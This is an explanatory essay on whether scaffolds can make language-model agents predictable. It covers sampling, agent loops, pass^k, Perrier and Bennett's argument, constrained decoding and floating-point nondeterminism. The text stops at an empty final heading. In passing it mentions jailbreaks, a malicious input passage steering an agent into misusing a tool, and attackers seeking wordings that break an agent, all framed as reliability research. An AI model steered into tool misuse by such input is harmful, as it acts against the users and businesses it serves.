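# Can scaffolding make language-model agents predictable?

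## Agents, scaffolds and three kinds of unpredictability

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to take actions towards a goal over several steps. Ordinary software around the model supplies instructions, keeps records, carries out the actions requested in the model's text, and runs the model again when there is more to do. Developers call this software the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, calls "scaffolding" a fuzzy term but gives the usual definition, which includes code built around the model and typically excludes code that alters the model's internals, such as further training.

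Agents of this kind write software and answer customers, work where predictability matters about as much as skill. A shop, for example, wants two customers with the same claim to get the same answer. Whether better scaffolds can ensure this is disputed. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that scaffolding can mask or lessen a model's unpredictability but cannot eliminate it. Judging that claim requires knowing where the unpredictability comes from, and it has more than one source.

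### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first turns the input into a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for a token in the model's vocabulary. From that sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred picks, and each pick changes the probabilities for all the later ones.

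The software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "We will refund the money to your" and the model gives "card" a probability of 0.7, "account" 0.2 and "wallet" 0.1. Over many draws, "card" comes up about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

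In practice, models are not quite repeatable even at temperature zero, though in theory they should be. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers who use its Claude models, warns that results at 0.0 are still not fully deterministic. Users also cannot always lower the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, reports that temperature and two related settings have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Cohere, another model developer, lets users fix the random draws with a number, the seed, so that consecutive identical requests give identical tokens, but it does not promise that this will last, because updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

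A model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change when it produces text, so any record of the exchange has to be kept outside the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* therefore instructs developers to send the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that conversation do not have to be the model's own. A developer can make some up, and the model will continue from them as it would from real ones. A test feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but the record is still outside the model.

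### One cycle of an agent

An agent is a loop around this process. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an unusually concrete account of the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its example starts with a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

The scaffold first assembles the input from general instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for using each, the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and finally the user's message. The model then produces text containing a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to run a command that prints the README. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request, and other software performs the operation. Here the scaffold runs the command, appends the request and the result to the input, and sends it all back to the model,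 which can then use the contents of the README to produce the next request. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call.

One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds to the model's input. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle at once, so Codex compacts the conversation when it passes a threshold, replacing the history with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary on request, which became the new input, so anything the summary left out was lost from the agent's working record.

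The randomness in this loop comes mainly from the model's text generation, since most of the other steps are conventional code. But the loop feeds each output back into the model. If the model happens to generate a slightly different command, the command may return a different result, and every later step then starts from different text. Two runs of the same task can therefore diverge early and follow different sequences of actions, called trajectories, until they end.

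### What memory, tools and multistep reasoning add

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) observe in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a scaffold changes what goes into the model, what its outputs can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings and how it arrives at an answer. A few standard components make most of these changes, and each adds something to the cycle above.

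A memory module is a store outside the model whose contents the scaffold puts back into the input as text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with a fresh context window and carries knowledge over through instructions written by the user and notes Claude has written for itself. Claude's notes are sampled like its other output, and a slightly wrong note becomes part of the input in later sessions.

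Tools let the model's text have effects. Each tool runs a program, which the agent often reaches through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that the program accepts. These programs can be entirely predictable even if the model calling them is not. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates service desks for an online shop and an airline, in which the same request to the same database always has the same effect. Some of the desks' rules are written into the tools. For example, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error, whatever the model has written. Other rules, such as the airline's baggage allowances, appear only in a policy document in the model's input, and the model must fill in the right number of bags itself. The rules in the tools hold in every run, while those that appear only in the policy document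 just make the right action more likely.

Multistep reasoning means having the model write out intermediate steps, plans or self-checks before it acts. The scaffold can request this in the instructions or provide a tool for it, such as Codex's tool for updating a task plan. This adds text between the input and the action, and the action then depends on that text too. Yao and colleagues found that agents which wrote a thought before each action did better than agents which wrote only the action, at least where the model wrote its actions as plain text. Some of this reasoning has since moved from the scaffold into the model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can adjust how much that model reasons before answering but cannot switch the reasoning off. This makes it harder than it was in 2024 to set up an experiment that compares an agent with and without multistep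 reasoning.

### Three kinds of unpredictability in one refund agent

Customer service is a good place to look for unpredictable behaviour, because an agent there has to follow rules through a conversation it does not control. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper on measuring such behaviour, lists the typical failures in this setting, including giving wrong information and breaking policies. The following agent is invented for illustration.

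An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop's policy is to refund the customer's card up to 30 days after delivery and to give store credit from day 31 to day 60. The scaffold places this policy in the model's input. The agent has tools to look up an order, refund a card, issue credit and pass the case to a person. A customer wants to return a kettle that arrived 29 days ago.

*Run-to-run variation* is different behaviour when the same agent gets the same task again. The shop replays the customer's message ten times against the same records. In nine runs the agent refunds the card, but in the tenth the model miscounts the days, writes that the 30-day period is over, and issues credit.

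*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in behaviour when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not. "I'd like to return this kettle for a refund" nearly always leads to a card refund, while "Kettle's going back, can I get my money back?" leads to store credit in four runs out of ten. The shop needs many runs of each wording to find this out, because a single run of each could not separate an effect of the wording from ordinary run-to-run variation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which changes irrelevant to the meaning shifted models' answers considerably, and the effect persisted in larger models and after further training.

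*Drift* is gradual departure from earlier instructions, facts or commitments during a long task or across sessions. Suppose the kettle is now one of several returns in a sixty-message conversation. Near the start, the agent promises free return postage. Later, the scaffold compacts the history into a summary that omits the promise, and the agent deducts postage from the refund. Drift can also happen when no text is lost. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point to findings that models make mistakes more often when their own previous responses, still in the input, contain errors.

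These three kinds of unpredictability can occur separately. If a model always gave the same output for exactly the same input, it would have no run-to-run variation, but the refund agent could still treat the two wordings differently and still forget the postage, because the input differs in both cases. Tests often mix different kinds. Yao and colleagues set their agents to temperature zero but had a second language model play the customer at temperature 1.0, so the customer's phrasing varied from trial to trial. An agent that failed some of those trials may have been varying by itself or reacting to the phrasing, and the score does not separate the two.

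### Masking, reducing and eliminating

The shop has several ways to respond to the occasional wrong store credit. It could *mask* the variation by replacing the agent's closing message with a fixed sentence, "Your return is complete." Every customer would then read the same words, but one in ten would still get store credit. It could *reduce* the variation by having the model work out the number of days with a calculator tool before deciding, which might lower the error rate from one run in ten to one in fifty. Or it could *eliminate* the error by having a programmer move the rule into the refund tool, so that the tool reads the delivery date and chooses between card and credit itself. No text from the model could then produce a store credit on day 29, provided the code is right and the agent has no other way to issue credit.

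This sort of elimination applies only to particular behaviours. The model can still call the refund tool for the wrong order, or fail to call it at all. So any claim that a scaffold makes an agent predictable, or that no scaffold can, should be specific about the behaviour it covers. Perrier and Bennett deny only elimination, so evidence that failures have become rarer does not by itself count against them.

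Repeated testing also cannot show that a scaffold has eliminated an error rather than made it rarer. If the refund agent still failed in 3% of runs, a test of one hundred independent runs would show no failures about one time in twenty. Being confident that an error is impossible requires checking in the code that no model output can lead to it.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

The common measure for rates of failure is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. They contrasted it with the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The older measure suits programming, where a developer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but an agent handling refunds gets only one attempt per customer.

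To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If nine of ten runs succeed and *k* = 2, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.8.

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how predictable they are, and pass^k can show the difference. An agent that succeeds at every task 90% of the time, independently on each run, has a pass^8 (the chance of eight successes in a row) of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.90. Anyone who has watched the second agent once on each task can say in advance where it will fail.

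One way to separate consistency from average success is to divide pass^k by the average success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of these tests in Southeast Asian languages, does this with three runs per task. A ratio of 1 means that, for each task, the agent either succeeds in every run or fails in every run. The table gives the same ratio for eight runs.

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | Ratio |
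|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Always succeeds at 90% of tasks, never at the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, simulated shop, 2024 | about 0.61 | under 0.25 | about 0.4 |
| Does nothing, simulated airline | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The GPT-4o row comes from Yao and colleagues. The model is now several generations old, but *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, still reports pass^k on the same tasks. If GPT-4o had been equally unreliable on every task, an average of 0.61 would have given a pass^8 of about 0.02. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, pass^8 would have been 0.61. The actual figure lies between these, so the agent succeeded almost every time on some tasks but only some of the time on many others.

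The last row shows that an agent can score consistently without doing anything useful. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent which returns immediately without doing anything scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks, for any value of *k*. In some tasks the agent should refuse the customer, for instance when a ticket is non-refundable. The scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that leaves the database untouched passes these tasks. The scoring also does not capture differences in how agents reach the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still count as a success.

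## The argument that a scaffold inherits the model's unpredictability

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that no scaffold can eliminate a model's unpredictability. The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it is mainly about the philosophical question of whether an agent built on a language model remains the same agent over time. The argument about predictability is spread over several parts of the paper.

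### Four properties of the model

Perrier and Bennett start from four properties, which they trace to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models.

*Statelessness* means that the model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, and *stochasticity* is the randomness that comes from sampling. *Semantic sensitivity* means that small changes in wording can produce very different outputs. Perrier and Bennett include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) under semantic sensitivity, along with "context attrition", in which an instruction loses influence as text accumulates around it.

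*Linguistic intermediation* means that everything the model receives about the world, and everything it does there, passes through tokens. The refund agent gets only descriptions of the kettle and the delivery van, and these may be incomplete or misleading. Perrier and Bennett cite AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, to show that such a layer can matter. Researchers first thought AIXI was optimal in a certain sense, but others later showed that its performance depended on which abstract computer its definition used.

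Stochasticity produces run-to-run variation, and semantic sensitivity produces prompt sensitivity. Statelessness is one cause of drift, as when the refund agent loses its promise of free postage. Linguistic intermediation would spread all of these to the rest of the agent. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) restates these four properties and proposes a way to measure them.

### The argument in numbered steps

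The argument is roughly as follows. Steps 1 to 4 are premises, step 5 is the conclusion, and step 6 is a further conjecture.

1. A language model is stateless, stochastic, sensitive to wording, and in contact with the world only through tokens.
2. A language-model agent makes its choices by running such a model.
3. Memory, tools and planning influence those choices only by putting text into the model or acting on text that comes out of it.
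4. The model can respond differently to the same text, or to different wordings of it, so anything that works through text is exposed to the model's unpredictability.
5. Scaffolding can therefore make erratic behaviour rarer or less visible, but cannot eliminate it.
6. Eliminating it would mean giving up generative breadth, the wide range of outputs that makes language models useful.

Perrier and Bennett support steps 3 and 4 by going through the components of a scaffold. They argue that a memory module is just another form of context, and that the model's output can still depart from what the module stores. The scaffold may also retrieve the wrong entries. In the refund example, a note saying "free postage promised" makes the right deduction more likely, but the agent can overlook the note or never receive it.

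They rate tools more highly. A tool usually requires its inputs in a fixed format, which makes behaviour more predictable, and its logs partly record what the agent did. But the model still writes the request, so the same instruction may trigger different tools in different contexts, and a malicious passage in the input can steer the agent into misusing a tool.

On planning, Perrier and Bennett acknowledge "impressive gains in reliability" from having a model write out its reasoning. But they object that the plan is itself text produced by the model, so "a single contradictory token can unravel the entire plan". A conventional program tracks its progress by updating a stored variable after each step, whereas the model writes a sentence describing its progress, which may be wrong.

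They conclude that scaffolding can reduce the odds of contradictory or drifting outputs, but that the underlying randomness and prompt sensitivity "never vanish". Elsewhere they are less categorical, calling it very unclear whether the problems can be remedied and allowing that future models might overcome some of them, for example by having state built in. Their argument is therefore best read as applying to scaffolds around current kinds of model.

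### A failure rate above zero may still be negligible

The premises imply that an agent's components are exposed to the model's unpredictability, but not how often this leads to a failure. If software samples from the full list of tokens, every token, and therefore every wrong reply, has a probability above zero. But the probability of a wrong reply could be one in ten or one in ten billion. A shop that handles a million refunds a year would make about 100,000 mistakes a year at the higher rate and about one every ten thousand years at the lower.

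The argument also does not show that run-to-run variation is always above zero. A model run at temperature zero, on a system that computes the probabilities identically each time, would have no such variation, though it could still be sensitive to wording. Engineers may or may not be able to build such a system at reasonable cost, but the argument does not rule it out.

A dispute over hallucination, in which a model produces false content, depends on the same gap. Earlier work proved that, for some sets of correct answers, any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Language models are computer programs, which one can in principle list. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that disagrees with the first program on infinitely many inputs, with the second on infinitely many others, and so on. Newspapers and researchers took this to mean that language models will always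 hallucinate.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but reject that reading. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. There are infinitely many possible customer messages longer than a million words, for instance, but a shop will hardly ever receive one.

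This theorem covers deterministic models giving single answers, so it does not show that any real agent has a negligible failure rate. It also assumes that inputs arrive with fixed probabilities, but an attacker looking for a wording that breaks the refund agent will deliberately send inputs that are rare among ordinary customers. Even a low failure rate adds up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes a thousand-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Still, the theorem shows that "cannot be eliminated" and "will matter in practice" are separate claims, and Perrier and Bennett's argument supports at most the first.

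### From identity to behaviour

Most of Perrier and Bennett's paper is about identity. They argue that language-model agents struggle to meet their four conditions for it: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings (identifiability), it remains the same agent during a session (continuity) and across sessions (persistence), and its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another (consistency).

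Some of these problems have little to do with behaviour. If two refund agents share a model, a memory store and a set of tools, it may be unclear whether the shop has two agents or one, but this doesn't matter to the shop as long as both refund the card on day 29.

Persistence and consistency are more closely tied to what the agent does, but Perrier and Bennett infer a lack of identity from unpredictable behaviour. Their example of failed persistence is an agent whose outputs differ widely even though the prompts and scaffold are the same. Using the lack of identity as evidence that behaviour is unpredictable would therefore be circular, so the claim about behaviour has to rest on the four properties of the model and on measurements of agents.

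The inference from model to agent also needs its own evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise the assumption that one can infer how an agent will behave from the answers its model gives outside the scaffold. An agent's model receives a long and complex stream of inputs, while a questionnaire gives it one short description of a usually hypothetical situation. They describe their case as preliminary and the question as open. If they are right, a bare model's instability is a poor guide to an agent's, because a scaffold could either amplify or dampen the model's variation.

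Perrier and Bennett say that changing the assumptions built into a scaffold can expose the unpredictability underneath. In an experiment in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers added a short instruction to a Codex-based agent, encouraging it to stop and report difficulties. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the mean score rose by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points across four configurations. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the changes were small and inconsistent in direction. So one sentence in a scaffold can matter, and its effect depends on the task. This supports Perrier and Bennett less than it may seem to, because the added sentence told the agent to do something new rather than just rewording its instructions.

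### Where ordinary code breaks the chain

The weakest premise is that scaffold components influence an agent's choices only through text (step 3). A scaffold also contains ordinary code, which can make some outputs impossible.

In constrained decoding, a program checks at each step which tokens would keep the output within a formal grammar and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This eliminates some errors. If the grammar describes a valid refund request, no sampled output can be an invalid one, though the request can still be incorrect. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem about the cost of hiring a vehicle. The model's formula had a syntax error when it was unconstrained, and adding constraints produced a well-formed formula that gave the wrong cost.

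Another method is to have a conventional program make the decision. *SafeRun* (2026) describes a system that writes training plans for runners. The model translates the runner's request into a specification, and a predefined solver builds the plan under hard safety rules that the model cannot override. The researchers contrast this with letting a model write its own planning code, which does not guarantee that the plan will follow the rules. The translation remains uncertain, because if the model misreads the request, the solver will produce a plan that obeys the safety rules but isn't what the runner asked for.

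Code can also set the order of an agent's steps. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), the program determines the sequence of steps, the branches and the tool use, and it calls the model only at set points. The model decides how to do each piece of work, such as a diagnosis. An agent built this way cannot skip a required identity check before a refund, but it can still do the check badly.

It is less clear how much such measures help an agent as a whole. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), a survey of earlier work, reports experiments by Dhage in which restricting an agent to a fixed set of states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on run-to-run reproducibility when used alone. The survey also describes a proposed standard that lets a separate program allow, deny or modify an agent's actions as it runs. The standard provides places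 to intervene but does not specify where in a business process the limits should go.

These cases, like the refund tool that reads the delivery date itself, show that the premise does not always hold. The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that the model's unpredictability can affect any choice a scaffold leaves to the model. This conclusion is much harder to deny, but it is also much weaker, because designers can decide which choices to leave. Perrier and Bennett's conjecture concerns how much an agent loses when designers take choices away.

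### Stability and generative breadth

Perrier and Bennett conjecture that language-model systems face a necessary trade-off between stability and power. They suggest that a more deterministic system will be more consistent but less expressive, general or versatile. They do not prove this, but liken it "in spirit" to no-free-lunch theorems and the bias-variance trade-off in statistics.

A no-free-lunch theorem is about average performance over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled "yes" or "no" and must guess the label of a new one. Of all the possible labellings that match the examples it has seen, exactly half label the new one "yes". Either guess is therefore right in half of them, so every learner has an average accuracy of 50%. This applies equally to rigid and flexible learners, so the theorem does not show that a rigid learner must be less versatile.

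Real problems are also very different from a random sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, whereas nearly all randomly labelled datasets are not. Neural networks also favour such simple patterns. Even networks designed for images did well on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays rearranged as images. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the shared structure of real data removes the limits the theorems seem to impose.

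The bias-variance trade-off is no more relevant, because "variance" there means how much a trained model's predictions change when its training data change, not how much an agent's behaviour changes between runs.

There is also reason to doubt the conjecture for run-to-run variation. "Breadth" could mean many different outputs for one request, or suitable outputs for many different requests. Fixing the random draws removes the first kind of breadth but need not affect the second. A model that always writes the same poem about kettles can still write a different poem about trains. The loss would matter to someone who wants twenty ideas from one prompt, but not to a shop that wants the same refund decision every time.

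#### The nearest theorems

Researchers have proved trade-offs between breadth and other desirable properties in *language generation in the limit*, a mathematical model of learning. A learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and must produce new strings from that language. It knows only that the language is on a certain list, which may be infinite.

Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the possible languages are "all integers from *i* upwards", for every *i*, and "all integers". After seeing 5, 9 and 3, the learner can safely produce 10, because every language on the list that contains 3 also contains 10. It cannot tell whether 2 is valid. If it never goes below the smallest number it has seen, it will produce only valid numbers, but it will always miss infinitely many of them when the language is "all integers". If it does go lower, it will produce invalid numbers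 when the language starts at the smallest number it has seen.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most interesting lists of languages, no learner in a large class can achieve both validity and full breadth. The class includes systems that generate one token at a time, even if they can call a code interpreter, so adding one does not remove the limit. Achieving both becomes possible if the learner also gets examples of invalid strings.

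*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), a follow-up, defines a learner as stable if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Covering all but finitely many valid strings is easier than covering all of them, unless the learner must be stable, in which case the two are equally hard. Requiring stability therefore reduces the breadth a learner can achieve in this setting, which is the closest result in this literature to a proof of Perrier and Bennett's conjecture.

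But the resemblance is mostly verbal, because the theorem is about learning from examples and Perrier and Bennett's claim is about how a finished system behaves. A learner whose set of possible outputs has stopped changing can still pick from that set at random each time, like an agent that gives different answers on every run. There is also no fixed trade-off between errors and breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that tolerating more errors adds no breadth for some lists of languages, and leaves open whether it adds any for others.

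#### What constraints cost in practice

Work on constrained decoding is a more direct test, because it examines what a model loses when code restricts its output. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss can be severe. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in one token, which gives it a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Such a pass can solve only a limited class of problems. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, this class excludes deciding whether a chain of one-way links connects one point in a graph to another. A model that can write out intermediate steps can solve this problem, because each step can use earlier results.

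The remedy is to change where the constraint applies. Banerjee and colleagues extend the grammar so that the output is reasoning followed by an answer in the required format. They prove that there is always a grammar of this kind that restores what the model had lost while keeping the answer in the right form. Their decoding method, CRANE, alternates between free and constrained text. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) goes further and constrains only the final answer. On one of the same tests, it reports gains of up to 32% over CRANE, whose rules had blocked useful functions such as rounding.

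A strict format therefore doesn't have to reduce a model's abilities, contrary to the simplest version of the conjecture. But these results also partly support Perrier and Bennett, because the model regains its abilities by reasoning freely again, and different runs can diverge during that reasoning before they reach a well-formed answer. Banerjee and colleagues' proofs also treat the model as deterministic, so they do not address run-to-run variation. It remains open whether an agent can stay versatile while its decisions, and not just their format, become stable.

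### Two objections and the replies

Perrier and Bennett consider the objections that the problems are not unique to language models, that a model's weights store information much as a memory does, and that its answers are not usually chaotic. They reply that nobody can reliably locate particular memories in the weights, that the stored information can be wrong, and that it is fairly easy to push a model into irrelevant answers.

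In this reply, Perrier and Bennett explain how models differ internally from other agents, but the objection was also about how much agents' behaviour varies. Human clerks miscount days and respond to a customer's tone. Showing that language-model agents are less predictable than clerks would require giving both the same cases several times, and Perrier and Bennett cite no such comparison. Their point about how easily a model can be misled is more persuasive, because testers can measure that behaviour.

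The other objection is that identity does not matter as long as the agent does its job. Perrier and Bennett concede that the extent of the problem is "largely an empirical question" and that the consequences may be limited in some cases, though they expect them to be considerable for complex, high-stakes planning. They add that other agents have a firmer basis for their identity. A person persists regardless of how others describe them, a corporation persists through legal practice, and a conventional software agent persists through its code.

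The concession is reasonable, but it means the argument no longer shows that a scaffold must inherit the model's unpredictability; whether it does has to be tested. The comparison with corporations may even count against the argument. A corporation has no single mind that remembers its commitments; it relies on contracts, records and people with defined powers. A scaffold can also give an agent records and limited permissions, and it consists of code, which Perrier and Bennett say makes conventional software agents stable.

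### When constraints are present, but never together

In a later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) make part of the argument precise. They wrote it for a debate about machine consciousness, but its central result applies to any agent that has to obey more than one constraint.

They describe an agent as a series of states, one for each small step such as a model call or a retrieval. A state includes the text in the context window, the contents of memory, the retrieved documents and any settings in the control code. A constraint is *active* in a state if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. A rule stored in a database is not active if the scaffold has not retrieved it.

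In a window of several consecutive steps, the constraints *occur* if each of them is active at some step, and they are *co-instantiated* if all of them are active together at one or more steps. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not vice versa.

For example, suppose the refund agent must follow the 30-day rule and honour its promise of free postage. Its scaffold has room for one retrieved document at a time. At step 1 the scaffold inserts the refund policy, and at step 2 it replaces the policy with notes on the customer.

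| In the model's input | Step 1 | Step 2 | At some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | yes | no | yes |
| Postage promise | no | yes | yes |
| Both together | no | no | no |

A tester who asks about the rule at step 1 and about the promise at step 2 will get two correct answers. But if the agent issues the refund at step 2, it won't have the rule in its context, so it may correctly include the postage but wrongly give store credit.

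In logical notation, ◇*p* means that *p* holds at some step in the window. ◇(*p* and *q*) implies both ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but the reverse can fail, as it does in the table. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that logicians have long known this. Their contribution is to apply it to agents and turn it into two scores: the share of windows in which all the constraints occur, and the share in which they are co-instantiated. If the refund agent's two documents kept alternating, the agent would score 1 for occurrence and 0 for co-instantiation on windows of two or more steps.

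Perrier and Bennett also show that a scaffold can make things worse by adding information. Suppose an agent's input includes a short block of instructions at every step. Then a new retrieval module inserts long documents that push part of the block out of the context window. Each instruction may still appear at some step, but no step includes all of them anymore.

The theorem proves only that such agents can exist. A scaffold can insert every constraint at every step. Perrier and Bennett themselves mention several ways to do this, including pinned instructions, settings that the control code keeps between turns, and a gate that blocks any action until all required constraints are active. The 30-day rule and the postage promise would fit in a few sentences at the top of every input.

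If a scaffold keeps its constraints only as text, the context window limits how many can be active together. The maximum is the window's length divided by the length of the shortest constraint. If each constraint takes at least 200 tokens, a window of 8,000 tokens holds at most 40, and a window of a million tokens holds at most 5,000. Fewer fit in practice, because the constraints share the window with the rest of the task. Constraints in code take up none of this space. In Perrier and Bennett's scheme, for example, a privacy rule can consist of a disabled tool.

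A model can still violate a constraint when all the constraints are in its input. It may give one of them little weight, or sample a token that violates it. The formal result therefore covers only one cause of drift, in which a commitment drops out of the input before it is needed. It does not address run-to-run variation or prompt sensitivity. Perrier and Bennett report no measurements of how often real scaffolds fail in this way. They propose logging which constraints are active at each step, then testing whether agents with higher co-instantiation scores behave more safely.

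## Whether the model itself can be made repeatable

The calculation that turns an input into probabilities has no random step, although Perrier and Bennett treat randomness as a permanent property of language models. The draws that follow use a pseudorandom number generator, which repeats the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Setting the temperature to zero removes these draws. Any remaining variation comes from how computers add numbers.

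The clearest measurement comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the text.

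Some of the eighty texts may give the same answer in different words. Both versions of that sentence are true, because Queens is in New York City, and the lab did not measure how far the texts differed in meaning.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. In double precision, a common format with about 16 decimal digits, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0 because the sum in brackets needs 20 digits and rounds back to −10^20.

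Language models often run in a much coarser format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to make the total round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again.

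Such errors usually don't change the output, because the most likely token stays the most likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that opposes deterministic inference, explains that when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

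A reversal like this can change what an agent does as well as what the model writes. Suppose "check" and "ask" are almost tied when the refund agent starts its next step. If the model picks "check", the agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle arrived 29 days ago. If it picks "ask", the agent asks the customer, who replies "just over a month ago", and the agent issues store credit. Both runs started from the same message at temperature zero but reached different decisions.

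### Why the order changes between runs

A common explanation for why a model's output can vary on the same input is that the many cores of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues and calls it incomplete. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

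The lab traces the variation mainly to other users' requests. A server processes several requests together, as a batch, because this is faster. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up sums differently depending on the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition, so the same message can get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

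The server is still deterministic by the lab's definition, because the same set of requests would always give the same results, but no user can control what everyone else sends.

Hardware can also affect repeatability. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons more briefly, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

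Longer reasoning creates more chances for a near tie, which is a problem for agents that write a lot before acting. However, these models answered set problems without tools, and a team that always uses the same hardware would have fewer sources of variation. Average scores can also be steadier than individual answers. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although its answer lengths varied by thousands of tokens.

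Yuan and colleagues reduce the variation by calculating with more digits. In the 32-bit format FP32, the variation in accuracy on AIME'24 disappeared for all four models, and on MATH500 it fell to between zero and about 0.2 points. To save memory, their software stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. The higher precision makes reversals much rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because the order of addition still affects the result.

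### Fixing the order, and what it costs

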